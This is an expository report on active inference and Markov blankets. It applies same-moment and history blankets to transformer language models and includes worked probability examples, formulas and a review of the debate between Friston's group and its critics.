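# Markov blankets and language models: where action, perception and environment fall in text generation

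## How a language model produces text, and what active inference claims

Language models are programs that write text by predicting it, one short piece at a time. Chatbots run on them, and so do software agents that browse the web or write code. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience, associated mainly with Karl Friston, which treats perceiving and acting as two ways of bringing predictions and sensations into agreement. The theory assumes a boundary between a system and its surroundings, with sensations coming in and actions going out. This boundary is hard to find in a language model because whatever the model writes becomes part of what it reads. When a chatbot reads a sentence it has just written, it could be perceiving, because the sentence arrives as input, remembering, because the model produced the sentence earlier, or still acting, because the reply is unfinished. Which of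 these it is doing depends on how the model produces text and on what exactly the theory claims.

### One step of generation

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common word such as "coat" may be a single token, while a rare surname takes several. The model computes each new token from the tokens in its context window, which has a maximum length. The tokens in the window at a given step are the context.

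Suppose a user types "It is ten below outside. What should I wear?" and the model has so far replied "Wear a warm". The context now holds the question and the three words of the reply. The program turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies and adds using the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, some layers also mix information across positions, so the computation at "warm" can draw on "ten below". The intermediate values are called activations. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) distinguishes weights from activations by when they change. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed in use, whereas the activations depend on the current input.

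The stack outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In an invented example, "coat" might get 0.6, "jacket" 0.25 and "hat" 0.03, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. The same weights and context give the same probabilities, apart from small rounding differences on real hardware. Chance enters with sampling, when the program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, often after sharpening or flattening them with a setting called temperature. If it draws "jacket", the program appends that token to the context and runs the whole procedure again. The model computes the next probabilities from this longer context, which includes "jacket" but no record that "coat" was more likely.

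Programs that run language models usually store some of the activations for tokens already processed, to avoid recomputing them at every step. In a text-generating transformer, each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, so later tokens cannot change the stored values, and reprocessing the whole context would produce the same ones. We can therefore describe a step as either rereading the sentence or remembering it. The next token has the same probabilities either way, so we cannot choose between the descriptions from the arithmetic alone.

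### One channel for every voice

Most contexts contain much text that the model did not write, including the user's messages, instructions from the company that runs the service, and the results of tools such as a web search. All of it enters as tokens, in a single sequence with the model's own output. Only role markers separate the contributions. These special tokens show where the user's turn, a tool's result and the model's reply each begin.

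To get a weather forecast, the model writes a request in an agreed format. The surrounding software detects the request, stops sampling, runs the search, appends the result to the context after the appropriate marker, and resumes sampling. Likewise, when the model samples the token that ends a turn, the software stops sampling and waits for the user.

An animal takes in light through its eyes and moves with its muscles, so separate organs handle perception and action. A transformer has no such separation for text. The word "jacket" starts as the same list of numbers and passes through the same weights whether the user typed it or the model sampled it. The model can treat the two cases differently only because of the word's position and the tokens around it, including the markers. The markers are also tokens, and the model has to learn during training what they mean, as it does with any other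 word.

That training comes in stages. The first produces a base model by training it only to predict the next token of existing text. Multiplying the model's probabilities for each successive token gives the probability of a whole text, and training pushes this distribution towards that of human writing, as Levine explains. The model doesn't sample during this stage, so whatever it predicts, the next token in the context is the one a human author wrote. In use, a base model continues documents. If the text so far resembles a questionnaire, it may well follow a question about winter clothing with another question.

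Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or agent. It trains the model to follow instructions and satisfy human preferences. Levine lists two later additions: training that shapes the model's personality and values, and reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming tasks whose answers a program can check. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the text it is trained on, and a reward based on the result determines how its weights change. The claim that language models act, or that they merely predict, may therefore be plausible for a model after one stage of training and quite wrong after another.

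### Cold, shivering and a coat

Predictive processing is the theory that brains work by predicting their input and reducing the error. For example, when a person steps outside in shirtsleeves in winter, the brain predicts a body at about 37°C and the sensations that go with it. The error is the difference between those predicted sensations and the cold that receptors in the skin detect.

The brain can reduce the mismatch by revising its belief, concluding that the evening is colder than it looked from the window and that the body is losing heat. It can also change the conditions that produce the sensation. The muscles shiver and generate warmth, or the person goes back inside for a coat. *Losing Ourselves*, a paper on depersonalisation and meditation, describes this generally as a choice between updating the model to fit the world and updating the world to fit the model. *Active Inference,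 homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* describes the body's automatic reflexes as loops that cancel errors of this kind, but argues that in complex environments they are not enough and animals must take action to survive. Shivering, for example, helps only for a while, so the person still needs the coat.

Active inference extends predictive processing by giving action the same function as perception. *Losing Ourselves* uses the term only for changing the world, and calls changing the model "perceptual inference". According to Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020), in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, the term originally covered the interplay of both. This broader sense better suits a question about boundaries because it includes influence in both directions.

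The brain does not simply learn to expect the cold, because some expectations are not open to revision. Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld (2016), in *The anticipating brain is not a scientist*, give the example of a person with a temperature of 39.8°C. If that person adopted 39.8°C as the expected temperature, they would be free of error for a short while and then die. Corcoran and colleagues likewise hold that an organism defends its strongest expectations, those about its own stability, by acting until its sensations match them. Levine calls a goal "a prediction the agent works to make true."

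### Surprisal and free energy

The theory measures mismatch by surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what occurred. An event with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, one with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 0.69 (using natural logarithms), and one with probability 1/1000 has a surprisal of 6.9. The term doesn't imply a feeling of surprise. Surprisal depends on the probability distribution used. A body temperature of 10°C has a very high surprisal for a human, but the distribution for a lizard is different, as Bruineberg and colleagues point out. For a language model, the distribution is over the next token.

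An organism cannot in general calculate the surprisal of its sensations. To do so it would have to add up the probability of the sensation under every possible state of the world, and the number of such states soon gets out of hand. De Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, gives the example of a small model with 80 unknown quantities, each of which can take ten values; the sum then has 10<sup>80</sup> terms, roughly the number of electrons in the universe. Variational free energy is a substitute that avoids the sum. Write *o* for the observation, *z* for its hidden causes, *p* for the organism's model and *q* for its current belief about the causes. Then

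$$F(q,o) \;=\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z\mid o)\big)\;-\;\log p(o)\;\;\ge\;\;-\log p(o).$$

The last term is the surprisal. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the current belief is from the belief that the observation would justify by Bayes's rule. It is never negative, so free energy is an upper bound on surprisal. This form of the formula still contains the intractable quantity, but the two terms add up to the average, under the belief *q*, of log *q*(*z*) − log *p*(*z*, *o*). Computing that average requires only the organism's own belief and model.

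Invented numbers can illustrate what each response to the cold achieves. Suppose that, in the person's model, the state "my body is losing heat fast" has a probability of 0.1, and the chance of feeling a chill is 0.8 in that state and 0.1 otherwise. A chill then has a probability of 0.08 + 0.09 = 0.17 and a surprisal of 1.77. If the person feels the chill but keeps the old belief, free energy is 2.09. Bayes's rule raises the probability of losing heat to 0.47, and adopting that belief lowers free energy to 1.77. No further change of belief can lower it, because 1.77 is the surprisal of the chill itself. If the person then puts on the coat and feels comfortable, which has a probability of 0.83 under the model, surprisal falls to 0.19.

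*The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) argues that, in general, minimising free energy lowers an upper bound on surprise but not necessarily surprise itself, although the literature often states that it minimises surprise. For living things, Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that perception can tighten the bound, but only action can lower surprise. An organism that perceived the cold perfectly but did nothing about it would still die. Anyone who applies the theory to a text generator therefore needs to explain how the generator acts to lower surprise, as a person does by putting on a coat in the cold.

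Choosing an action also requires predicting its sensory results, so active inference scores courses of action by a related quantity, expected free energy. The score compares expected sensations with a separate distribution of those the agent would like to have, and it rewards sensations that carry information about the hidden state of the world. Levine presents these two features as the standard answers to the objection that, if the score counted only how predictable the coming sensations were, the best plan would be to sit in a dark, quiet room.

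Researchers disagree about how literally to take these claims. Friston's broader claim, the free-energy principle, covers living systems in general, including bacteria, but Bruineberg and colleagues doubt that what bacteria do amounts to inference in any ordinary sense. Corcoran and colleagues concede that a system may behave as if it minimised free energy without performing any such computation. De Vries, who wants to build robots based on the theory, says that interpreting a system's internal states as beliefs is an extra step that the equations of motion do not require. So describing a language model successfully in these terms would not by itself show that the model has beliefs or acts on them.

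### The four kinds of state

To apply the theory, one chooses a system and sorts the states of the world into four classes relative to it. Internal states lie inside the system; if the system is a brain, they are the states of its neurons. Sensory states are the part of the boundary through which the outside affects the inside, such as the states of receptors in the skin. Active states are the part through which the inside affects the outside, such as the states of the muscles. External states are everything beyond the boundary, including the night air, the coat and, if the system is only the brain, the temperature of the blood.

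*Knowing one's place*, a paper on how cells find their positions in a growing body, adds that sensory states influence internal states but internal states do not influence them. Likewise, active states influence external states but external states do not influence them. Sensory and active states together make up the Markov blanket. *Markov blankets in the brain* cautions that this is a statistical boundary and need not follow a physical surface such as a membrane.

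Action and perception connect the four classes in a loop. The muscles fetch the coat, the coat warms the skin, the skin signals the brain, and the brain stops driving the muscles. De Vries makes this closed loop the defining property of a physical agent and contrasts it with "offline" AI systems, which have no embodied interaction with their surroundings. A language model that calls a search engine has at least part of the loop, since it sends out a request and gets back text that it did not write and could not fully predict. Ordinary generation is a stranger case, because the only new input at each step is the token the model just sampled, such as "jacket".

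## Markov blankets and the four kinds of state

Active inference takes its idea of a boundary from the Markov blanket, a statistical concept that originally had nothing to do with brains or organisms. The original concept applies to diagrams in which influence runs one way. A creature that senses and acts forms a loop with its environment, and since 2020 mathematicians have argued over whether such a loop has a Markov blanket.

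### Parents, children and the children's other parents

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term "Markov blanket" for Bayesian networks. In these diagrams, each node stands for a variable, an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly influences the second, and no chain of arrows leads back to where it began. A node's Markov blanket is a set of other nodes such that, if you know their values, you learn nothing more about the node from the rest of the network. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual rule for finding a blanket, which is to take the node's parents (the nodes with arrows into it), its children (the nodes its own arrows reach) and the children's other parents.

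Five variables from a cold evening make an example:

hook → coat → chill ← wind, and chill → shivering.

A person is more likely to wear a coat if it hangs on the hook by the door. The coat and the wind both affect whether the person feels a chill, and the chill causes shivering. The Markov blanket of "coat" therefore contains the hook (its parent), the chill (its child) and the wind (the child's other parent), but not shivering.

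The wind belongs in the blanket, even though it has no effect on what anyone wears, because it changes how likely it is that a person who feels a chill is wearing the coat. Suppose that, with a coat on the hook, the person wears it half the time. In still air the chance of a chill is 0.1 with the coat and 0.8 without it; in wind it is 0.6 with the coat and 0.9 without. If we learn that the person feels a chill and the air is still, the probability that they are wearing the coat drops to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8), or 0.11. If the wind is blowing, it drops only to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.9), or 0.40, because the wind is another possible explanation for the chill. Seeing the person shiver then changes neither figure, since the coat affects shivering only through the chill.

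The definition extends from single nodes to sets of variables. A set *b* is a Markov blanket between *x* and *y* if

$$p(x,y\mid b)=p(x\mid b)\,p(y\mid b),$$

so that once *b* is known, *x* carries no information about *y*. The two can still vary together when *b* is unknown. Da Costa, Friston and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes*, give a small case with one external variable η, one boundary variable *b* and one internal variable μ, all following bell curves. They describe it by the precision matrix, the inverse of the matrix of covariances:

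$$\Pi=\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\1&2&1\\0&1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows and columns stand for η, *b* and μ, in that order. In a Gaussian distribution, a zero in this matrix means that two variables are independent given all the others, so the zeros in the corners show that *b* is a Markov blanket between η and μ. Inverting the matrix gives a correlation of 1/3 between η and μ, which disappears when *b* is fixed.

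Fixing *b* also gives a best estimate for each side, here −*b*/2 for both. Each boundary state therefore pairs an expected internal state with an expected external one, and proponents of the theory use this pairing to say that internal states encode beliefs about what lies outside. Da Costa and colleagues give the example of an image on the retina, which corresponds to an expected scene in the world and an expected pattern of activity in the visual cortex. But Aguilera and colleagues point out that in linear systems like this one, such a mapping can exist with or without a Markov blanket, so the pairing is weaker evidence for a boundary than it may appear.

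### Which states may influence which

In *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics*, Friston (2019) starts by arguing that to count as a thing, something must have internal states that are statistically separable from everything else, which implies a Markov blanket. He applies this at every scale, from planets and cities down to brains and cells, though whether nature contains such boundaries is a separate question.

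The four classes come from splitting the blanket according to what influences it. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) write the permitted influences as a condition on the equations of motion. The table gives that condition in words.

| Direct influence of | on external states | on sensory states | on active states | on internal states |
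|---|---|---|---|---|
| external states | yes | yes | no | no |
| sensory states | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| active states | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| internal states | no | no | yes | yes |

"Yes" means that the division allows the influence, not that every system has it. The rows for sensory and active states are identical. They differ only in their columns, each of which has a single "no". A sensory state may even affect the outside directly, as when warm skin heats the air next to it. But no external state may directly influence an active state. If a gust of wind can push a person's arm aside, the position of the arm is not an active state, even if the muscles usually control it.

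The standard illustration is a cell. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, use a bacillus, a rod-shaped bacterium. The surrounding fluid is external, the contents of the cell are internal, the membrane is sensory, and the protein filaments just beneath it, which can change the cell's shape, are active. In their drawing, each layer interacts only with its neighbours, so the membrane doesn't affect the interior directly and the filaments don't affect the fluid directly. The table permits both of these influences, and a brain needs both, because muscles move objects and receptors send signals inward.

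### The steady-state assumption

Independence is a property of a probability distribution, so anyone who claims that a system has a blanket must say in which distribution. Work on the free-energy principle usually begins with an equation of the form

$$\dot{x}=f(x)+\omega .$$

Here *x* collects the states of all four classes, *f* gives the average direction and speed of change at each point, and ω is random noise. The steady-state assumption is that *p*(*x*), the probability of finding the whole system in state *x*, does not change over time, even though the states do. For example, a person's skin temperature rises and falls through the day, but the share of time it spends near 33°C may stay the same from month to month. Da Costa and colleagues explain the assumption as meaning that the system's overall configuration persists and does not dissipate. Because *p* stays the same, a blanket in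 *p* holds at every moment.

A living organism's steady state lasts only while energy flows through it, so it is not an equilibrium. A corpse at room temperature has also settled into a stable distribution, but that distribution persists without an energy supply. Even for living things, the steady-state assumption is an idealisation, since organisms grow and age. It fits best over periods when these changes are small.

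With the distribution fixed, the disputed claim is that the internal and external states at a particular moment are independent of each other, given the sensory and active states at that same moment. This report calls this a same-moment blanket; the technical literature uses the term "time-synchronous".

### Why a loop does not guarantee a blanket

The table does not by itself establish a same-moment blanket, although Friston's early papers took it to do so. It shows that internal and external states influence each other only through the boundary, but inferring a blanket from this requires Pearl's rule, which applies only to networks without loops. A body has loops. For example, shivering warms the skin and so weakens the chill that caused it. Adding that arrow to the cold-evening diagram creates a loop, so the rule no longer applies.

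Biehl and colleagues found two definitions of the blanket in Friston's work. The 2013 definition consisted of the permitted influences in the table, while later ones required statistical independence. The group proved by counterexample that neither definition implies the other. Their first example has one variable of each class. Each variable drifts back towards zero at a rate of 1, every permitted influence between different variables has a strength of −2/3, and every forbidden influence is zero. The steady state has a precision matrix like the one above, but the entry linking internal and external states is −12/85, or about −0.14, whereas statistical independence requires zero. This entry corresponds to a correlation of about 0.15 between internal and external states when all the blanket states are known.

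Biehl and colleagues held one of the coupling strengths fixed, varied the other, and found that the entry is zero only at a few isolated values, so the failure is not peculiar to these numbers. In their second example, inside and outside act on each other directly, yet they are independent given the boundary. The permitted influences are set to −1/2, and each forbidden influence has a strength of about −0.08, chosen to make the entry zero. At that strength, the direct influences cancel the correlation that the loop creates.

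Aguilera and colleagues asked how often a sensorimotor loop has a same-moment blanket. They studied linear systems whose parts influence one another weakly, on the reasoning that if the blanket fails there, it is unlikely to do better in something as complicated as an animal. To a first approximation, counting each influence once, the blanket holds. At the next level of precision, where products of two influences count, a term appears. For one variable of each class it is

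$$H_{\eta\mu}\approx-\frac{1}{4\varsigma^{2}}\left(C_{\eta s}C_{\mu s}+C_{\eta a}C_{\mu a}\right).$$

*H*<sub>ημ</sub> is the internal–external entry of the precision matrix, *C*<sub>ηs</sub> is the strength of the sensory state's influence on the external state, the other *C* terms follow the same pattern, and ς² is the amount of noise. Each product combines the effects of one boundary state on the internal and external states. A random fluctuation in the sensory state shifts both of them. By the time they have responded, the sensory state has changed again, so its present value no longer fully explains why they changed together.

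By the formula, if every influence has a strength of 0.1 and the noise is set to 1, the leftover correlation is about 0.005, which is small enough to ignore for many purposes. In Biehl's more tightly coupled example, it is thirty times as large. A same-moment blanket can therefore be a fair approximation for a system that interacts weakly with its surroundings, but a poor one for the strongly interacting systems the theory was meant to describe.

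The term is absent from some layouts. In a one-way ring, external states affect sensory states, which affect internal states, which affect active states, which affect external states, so no boundary state influences both sides. The term is absent from the two-layered bacillus for the same reason. Aguilera and colleagues add that stronger influences generally break the blanket in these layouts too, unless every influence is matched by an equal one in the opposite direction. They compare this confusion to one in neuroscience, between brain regions that are connected by nerve fibres and brain regions whose activity is correlated.

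### Friston's reply and its price

Friston, Da Costa and Parr replied to Biehl's group within months and conceded the central point. They agree that coupling alone does not give a blanket, and that one cannot apply the rule about parents and children directly to a system's dynamics. They describe the criticism as "completely understandable", because the early papers had left a condition unstated. But they argue that the free-energy principle was only ever about systems that have both the sparse influences and the independence, so the task is to find out which systems have both.

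Their answer uses a standard way of splitting the flow *f* in two. Imagine a bowl whose lowest point is the most probable state. One part of the flow rolls downhill, towards more probable states, and offsets the scattering effect of noise. The other, called solenoidal, circles round the bowl at a constant height and never gets any closer to the bottom. In a linear system the two combine as

$$J=(Q-\Gamma)H .$$

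*J* lists the direct influences, *H* is the precision matrix that records same-moment dependence, Γ is the strength of the noise and *Q* is the circling part of the flow. If *Q* is zero and noise acts on each variable separately, *J* and *H* have zeros in the same places, so a direct influence is missing exactly where a same-moment dependence is missing. If *Q* is not zero, an entry of *J* can be zero because several non-zero terms cancel, so the zeros of *J* and *H* may be in different places.

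The reply therefore depends on conditions that are not in the table. The system must be at steady state, and no state may be influenced by all the others. Most importantly, no circling flow may link internal or active states with external or sensory ones. Friston and colleagues still allow such flow between internal and active states, and between external and sensory states. For example, the brain's pacemakers for breathing link internal and active states, and an eardrum vibrating with the air around it links sensory and external ones. Friston and colleagues conclude that under these conditions, internal and external states are independent given the boundary.

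Banning circling flow across the boundary also restricts how a system can act and perceive. Aguilera and colleagues calculated that, in weakly coupled systems, the circling flow between active and external states is, to a first approximation, proportional to the direct influence of active states on external ones. The same holds between sensory and internal states. Removing the flow therefore means removing those influences, so that muscles no longer act directly on objects and receptors no longer signal directly to the brain. This leaves the layout of the bacillus, with matching influences in both directions between layers. Biehl and colleagues had reached a similar layout from a stricter version of the ban, and doubted that "sensory" and "active" were still fitting names for its two middle layers. Friston and colleagues answer that such chains may be everywhere in systems whose parts affect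 only their neighbours. That is plausible for a cell, but much less so for an animal that can see a coat across the room and fetch it.

Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, defend the principle but accept that sparse influences do not guarantee a blanket, and they work out when sparse influences do produce one. In nonlinear systems, it also helps if the circling link between two states does not depend on a third state elsewhere. They expect this to hold for neighbouring particles or animals moving in a group, but leave checking realistic models to later work. They also argue that exceptions should become rarer as systems grow. If interactions are local, most entries in *Q* and *H* are zero, and in a large system the products that could spoil a blanket vanish with a probability approaching 1. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues (2023), in *On Bayesian Mechanics*,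 likewise regard blankets as rare in small systems and everywhere in large ones. However, the argument from size assumes that most same-moment dependencies are already absent, which is close to its conclusion.

Biehl and colleagues do not direct their critique at engineering work, such as designing a robot to minimise free energy, because that work assumes the agent from the outset. The dispute concerns the stronger claim that any system with a suitable boundary will look as if it were inferring the state of the world. After the reply, the independence of inside and outside has to be established case by case, and a diagram of the system's inputs and outputs is not enough to do so.

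### Memory and the history blanket

If a system has memory, there is reason to expect the same-moment blanket to fail. Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022) argue in *Embracing sensorimotor history* that there is rarely reason to assume that internal and external states are independent given the present sensory and active states, and often reason to assume that they are not.

To see why, unroll the loop in time. Instead of one node for each class of state, draw a fresh copy at every moment, with arrows running only from one moment to the next. The loops disappear, because no arrow runs backwards in time, and Pearl's methods apply again. Write *b* for the sensory and active states together. Yesterday's boundary state *b*<sub>1</sub> has arrows to today's internal state μ<sub>2</sub>, today's external state η<sub>2</sub> and today's boundary state *b*<sub>2</sub>. It is a common ancestor of inside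 and outside:

$$\mu_2\leftarrow b_1\rightarrow\eta_2 .$$

Knowing *b*<sub>2</sub> does not block this path, since the path does not run through *b*<sub>2</sub>. The two sides remain dependent unless *b*<sub>2</sub> happens to preserve everything relevant about *b*<sub>1</sub>. The extra term that Aguilera and colleagues found in their equations involves the same kind of shared cause.

A theorem called the data processing inequality shows how much a same-moment blanket would rule out. If internal states are related to external ones only by way of *b*, then they can hold no more information about the outside than *b* does:

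$$I(\mu;\eta)\le I(b;\eta).$$

*I* stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If a blanket is defined at a single moment, an organism could know nothing about the world beyond what its receptors and muscles show at that moment.

A memorised phone number is a counterexample. Suppose someone memorises a random seven-digit number from a slip of paper and puts the slip in a drawer. An hour later, while they are eating dinner, the number in their memory still matches the number in the drawer, so the two share about 23 bits of information. Their eyes are on the plate and their hands hold a knife and fork, so the present boundary contains almost none of those bits. Inside and outside are therefore strongly dependent given the boundary. A larger brain or more local connections would not change this, because any agent that remembers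 what it no longer perceives violates the inequality.

Biehl and colleagues found the same limit in newer versions of Friston's theory, which assign beliefs to the most likely internal state given the boundary, rather than to the actual internal state. The boundary completely determines this most likely state, so the state can never predict the outside better than the boundary does. They therefore questioned whether the beliefs belonged to the internal states at all.

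Virgo and colleagues' repair is to condition on the past as well. Inside and outside become independent given the whole record of sensory and active states, together with the states in which the two sides started. This is a history blanket, or "time-unrolled" blanket in the literature. The proof is short if the noise in each part is independent. At every step the next external and sensory states depend only on the present external and boundary states, while the next internal and active states depend only on the present internal and boundary states. Multiplying these probabilities over all steps gives one group of factors that contains external but no internal states, and another that contains internal but no external ones. Once the boundary record is fixed, the two groups separate:

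$$p(\eta_{1:T},\mu_{1:T}\mid b_{0:T},\eta_0,\mu_0)=p(\eta_{1:T}\mid b_{0:T},\eta_0)\;p(\mu_{1:T}\mid b_{0:T},\mu_0).$$

The subscript 0:*T* means every moment from the start to *T*. In the phone number case, the record includes the time when the digits fell on the retina. Someone who had that record would learn nothing more about the slip of paper by examining the person's memory. The starting states matter because the person may have learned the number before the record began, in which case their memory would match the slip for a reason missing from the record.

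This proof depends on the restrictions in the table. If a gust of wind could move the arm directly while the muscles also moved it, a single factor would contain both external and internal states, and the product would no longer split. But the history blanket requires neither the steady state nor the ban on circling flow. It holds for both strongly and weakly coupled systems, and for an agent that changes throughout its life.

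The drawback of a history blanket is that nobody can point to it as they could to a membrane, because it consists largely of past states, and most organisms keep only fragments of the record. It also can't simply be added to the existing theory, which interprets the average change in a system, given its present boundary state, as inference. Aguilera and colleagues object to that step in particular because averaging discards the system's own history, which is crucial for predicting what it will do next. They compare it to saying that a population's behaviour maximises fitness on average, which is of little help in predicting what one animal with its own history will do.

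Some defenders of the free-energy principle have since moved towards histories too. In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, Sakthivadivel (2022) accepts much of Aguilera's mathematics and agrees that the version based on momentary states is unsuitable for certain simple systems. He conjectures that a version based on paths, the trajectories a system takes through its states, would restore the principle's explanatory power. Ramstead and colleagues call such a version "path-tracking" and include it among the three forms of the theory they review. A theory of paths suits a system that retains its past. A language model is closer to this than most organisms are, because its context preserves much of what it has read and written.

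## Drawing the division around a transformer

Nobody knows all the influences inside an animal, so an unrolled graph of its loop with the world is partly guesswork. For a transformer, we can draw the whole graph and read off which parts are independent of each other, because engineers specified every calculation it performs and it runs in steps, one for each token.

### The unrolled graph of a conversation

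In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) present most of this graph for a single reply. They represent the random draw behind each token as a separate variable, independent of the others, so each step is deterministic once that variable's value is known. They also describe language models as stateless, meaning that the models keep no internal memory beyond the text. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) uses the same equation for the next token but lists the model as an input, along with the text and the random draw.

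A conversation also has outside parties, who write some of the tokens. At step *t*, let *C<sub>t</sub>* be the context, *W* the weights, *A<sub>t</sub>* the activations, *U<sub>t</sub>* the random draw and *T<sub>t</sub>* the token that joins the context. Let *E<sub>t</sub>* be the state of everything outside, including what the user knows and what a search engine would return. Then

$$A_t=g(C_t,W),\qquad T_t=\begin{cases}s(A_t,U_t)&\text{if the model writes,}\\ r(E_t)&\text{if someone else writes,}\end{cases}\qquad C_{t+1}=C_t\circ T_t ,$$

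where ∘ means "followed by". The outside changes too, partly by itself and partly because people read what the model writes, so arrows run from *E<sub>t</sub>* and *T<sub>t</sub>* to *E*<sub>*t*+1</sub>.

Each token the user types, as in "ten below", has an arrow from *E*, while a token the model generates, such as "jacket", has arrows from *A* and *U*. Both kinds of token then have the same arrow into the next context. The weights have an arrow into the activations at every step. Because the weights stay fixed in use, no arrow runs from the conversation back to them. An earlier arrow does run to them from the training text, which came from the same world the user lives in.

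### Activations, given the context and the weights

In this graph, every path from the outside to the current activations passes through the context or the weights. Suppose we know that the context is *c* and the weights are *w*. The activations then have only one possible value:

$$p(A_t=a\mid c,w,e)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }a=g(c,w),\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The outside state *e* does not appear on the right-hand side, so learning it changes nothing. It follows that

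$$p(a,e\mid c,w)=p(a\mid c,w)\,p(e\mid c,w),\qquad\text{or}\qquad I(A_t;E\mid C_t,W)=0 .$$

Here *E* can be the state of the world at any time, before or after step *t*.

This is a history blanket, and a transformer has one by construction. The context lists, in order, the tokens the model received and the tokens it emitted. If we call the received tokens sensory and the emitted tokens active, the context is a literal sensorimotor record, which is what Virgo and colleagues condition on in their general theorem. A transformer computes its activations from this whole record at every step. The record is also stored in the present as text, which anyone with access to the server could print.

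Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, reach a similar picture from control theory. They treat the model as a dynamical system whose state is a sliding window of past tokens, which they call a "scratch pad". They argue that this window should not be called a mental state because it is "just a copy of the data", and they use that term only for the activations.

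We need to fix the whole context, including instructions that many services add and the user never sees. Liu and colleagues show that when instructions are hidden, several different sequences of activations can be compatible with the same visible output. Fixing only the visible chat therefore doesn't fix the blanket, and the activations can still share information with the company that wrote the instructions.

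A similar problem arises when a long conversation fills the context window and the program has to drop the oldest tokens. If the program recomputes the activations from the remaining tokens, conditioning on those tokens is enough. But if it saves time by keeping activations from before the deletion, those activations still depend on the deleted tokens, so we have to condition on the deleted tokens too.

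Real servers break the independence slightly because they process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The order matters because computers round after each addition. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which builds on He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), names varying batch sizes as the largest reason why the same prompt can produce different outputs. The number of other people using the service is an external state that influences the activations without passing through any token. SGLang, a program for running language models, can remove this influence with calculations that do not depend on the batch size. Without those calculations,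 the influence depends on how busy the server is and is unrelated to what the user knows.

### Eight codes and an "OK"

Suppose a user types a door code at the start of a chat. It is one of eight equally likely codes, so learning it provides 3 bits of information. The chat then continues for hundreds of tokens that would have been the same for any code, and the latest token is "OK".

Take "OK" alone as the boundary. It gives no clue to the code, so each of the eight still has a probability of 1/8. But the model computes its activations from a context that includes the code. If they differ for all eight codes, anyone able to read them could work out what the user has in mind, and the two share 3 bits. If they differ only between odd and even codes, they share 1 bit. Now take the whole context as the boundary. The code is there in the text, the activations have a single possible value, and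 they share nothing further with the user:

$$I(A_t;E\mid T_{t-1}=\text{“OK”},W)\le 3\text{ bits},\qquad I(A_t;E\mid C_t,W)=0 .$$

The second figure stays at zero even when the context leaves the code uncertain. If the user mistypes the code one time in eight, entering one of the seven wrong codes at random, someone who reads the whole chat is still uncertain of the true code by about 0.89 bits. Given "OK" alone, the activations can share up to 2.1 bits with the user's memory. Given the context and the weights, they share none, so examining them reveals no more about the true code than the typed code does.

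The latest token would be a sufficient boundary only for a model that read one token at a time, and an ordinary transformer can draw on the entire context. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (2024) describes a design between the two, in which the model writes out its reasoning about a question and then predicts the answer from that reasoning alone. If the user put the code in the question and the reasoning left it out, the activations that produce the answer could not contain it.

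The code resembles the phone number memorised before dinner, but the person carries the number in their head and still knows it after the slip of paper has gone into the drawer. The transformer has the code in its transcript, so if the code drops out of the context window and the program recomputes the activations, the new activations no longer share those 3 bits with the user.

### What the weights bring in

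The result would not hold if we fixed only the context. Suppose two evenly matched teams played a final before the model's training ended, and the training text included reports of the match. A user asks who won. The answer isn't in the context, but the activations may well differ depending on which team won, so given the context alone, the activations share up to 1 bit of information with a fact about the world. That information came in through the weights, which would have been different if the other team had won. If we fix the weights as well, the shared information is again zero.

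Liu and colleagues point out that activations depend on all past data, not just the data in the window, because the weights are a function of the training data. The weights therefore have the same role as the starting states in the general theorem, and we can call the world independent of the activations only if we hold the weights fixed. This qualification is important for a language model because most of what it can tell a user about the world was in its weights before the conversation started.

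With the weights fixed, the data processing inequality applies to the current user:

$$I(A_t;E\mid W)\le I(C_t;E\mid W).$$

The activations can't add information, but they may put the existing information into a more useful form, for instance by combining "ten below" with "wear" so that "coat" becomes likely.

### Why the result is cheap

A quantity with only one possible value is independent of everything. Given the context and the weights, a transformer's activations have only one possible value, so they are trivially independent of the user. In the same sense, they are independent of a second copy of the model processing the same context on another server, even though the two sets of activations are identical. By the same reasoning, a pocket calculator has a history blanket, because its display depends only on its circuits and the keys pressed so far.

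The theorem rules out more for a living thing than for a transformer. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, measure how uncertain the path of the internal states remains once we know the whole path of the boundary and the starting states. All of that uncertainty comes from random fluctuations inside the system. They prove that also learning the path of the external states would not reduce it. A cell's interior fluctuates all the time, and the theorem excludes the possibility that those fluctuations are correlated with events outside. A transformer's activations have no such uncertainty to reduce.

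Chance enters a transformer only when the program samples a token, which then goes into the context. If the program draws "jacket" where "coat" was more likely, the next activations depend on the draw only through the word "jacket", which anyone can read. In a cell, by contrast, a random event can stay inside for hours before it affects the membrane.

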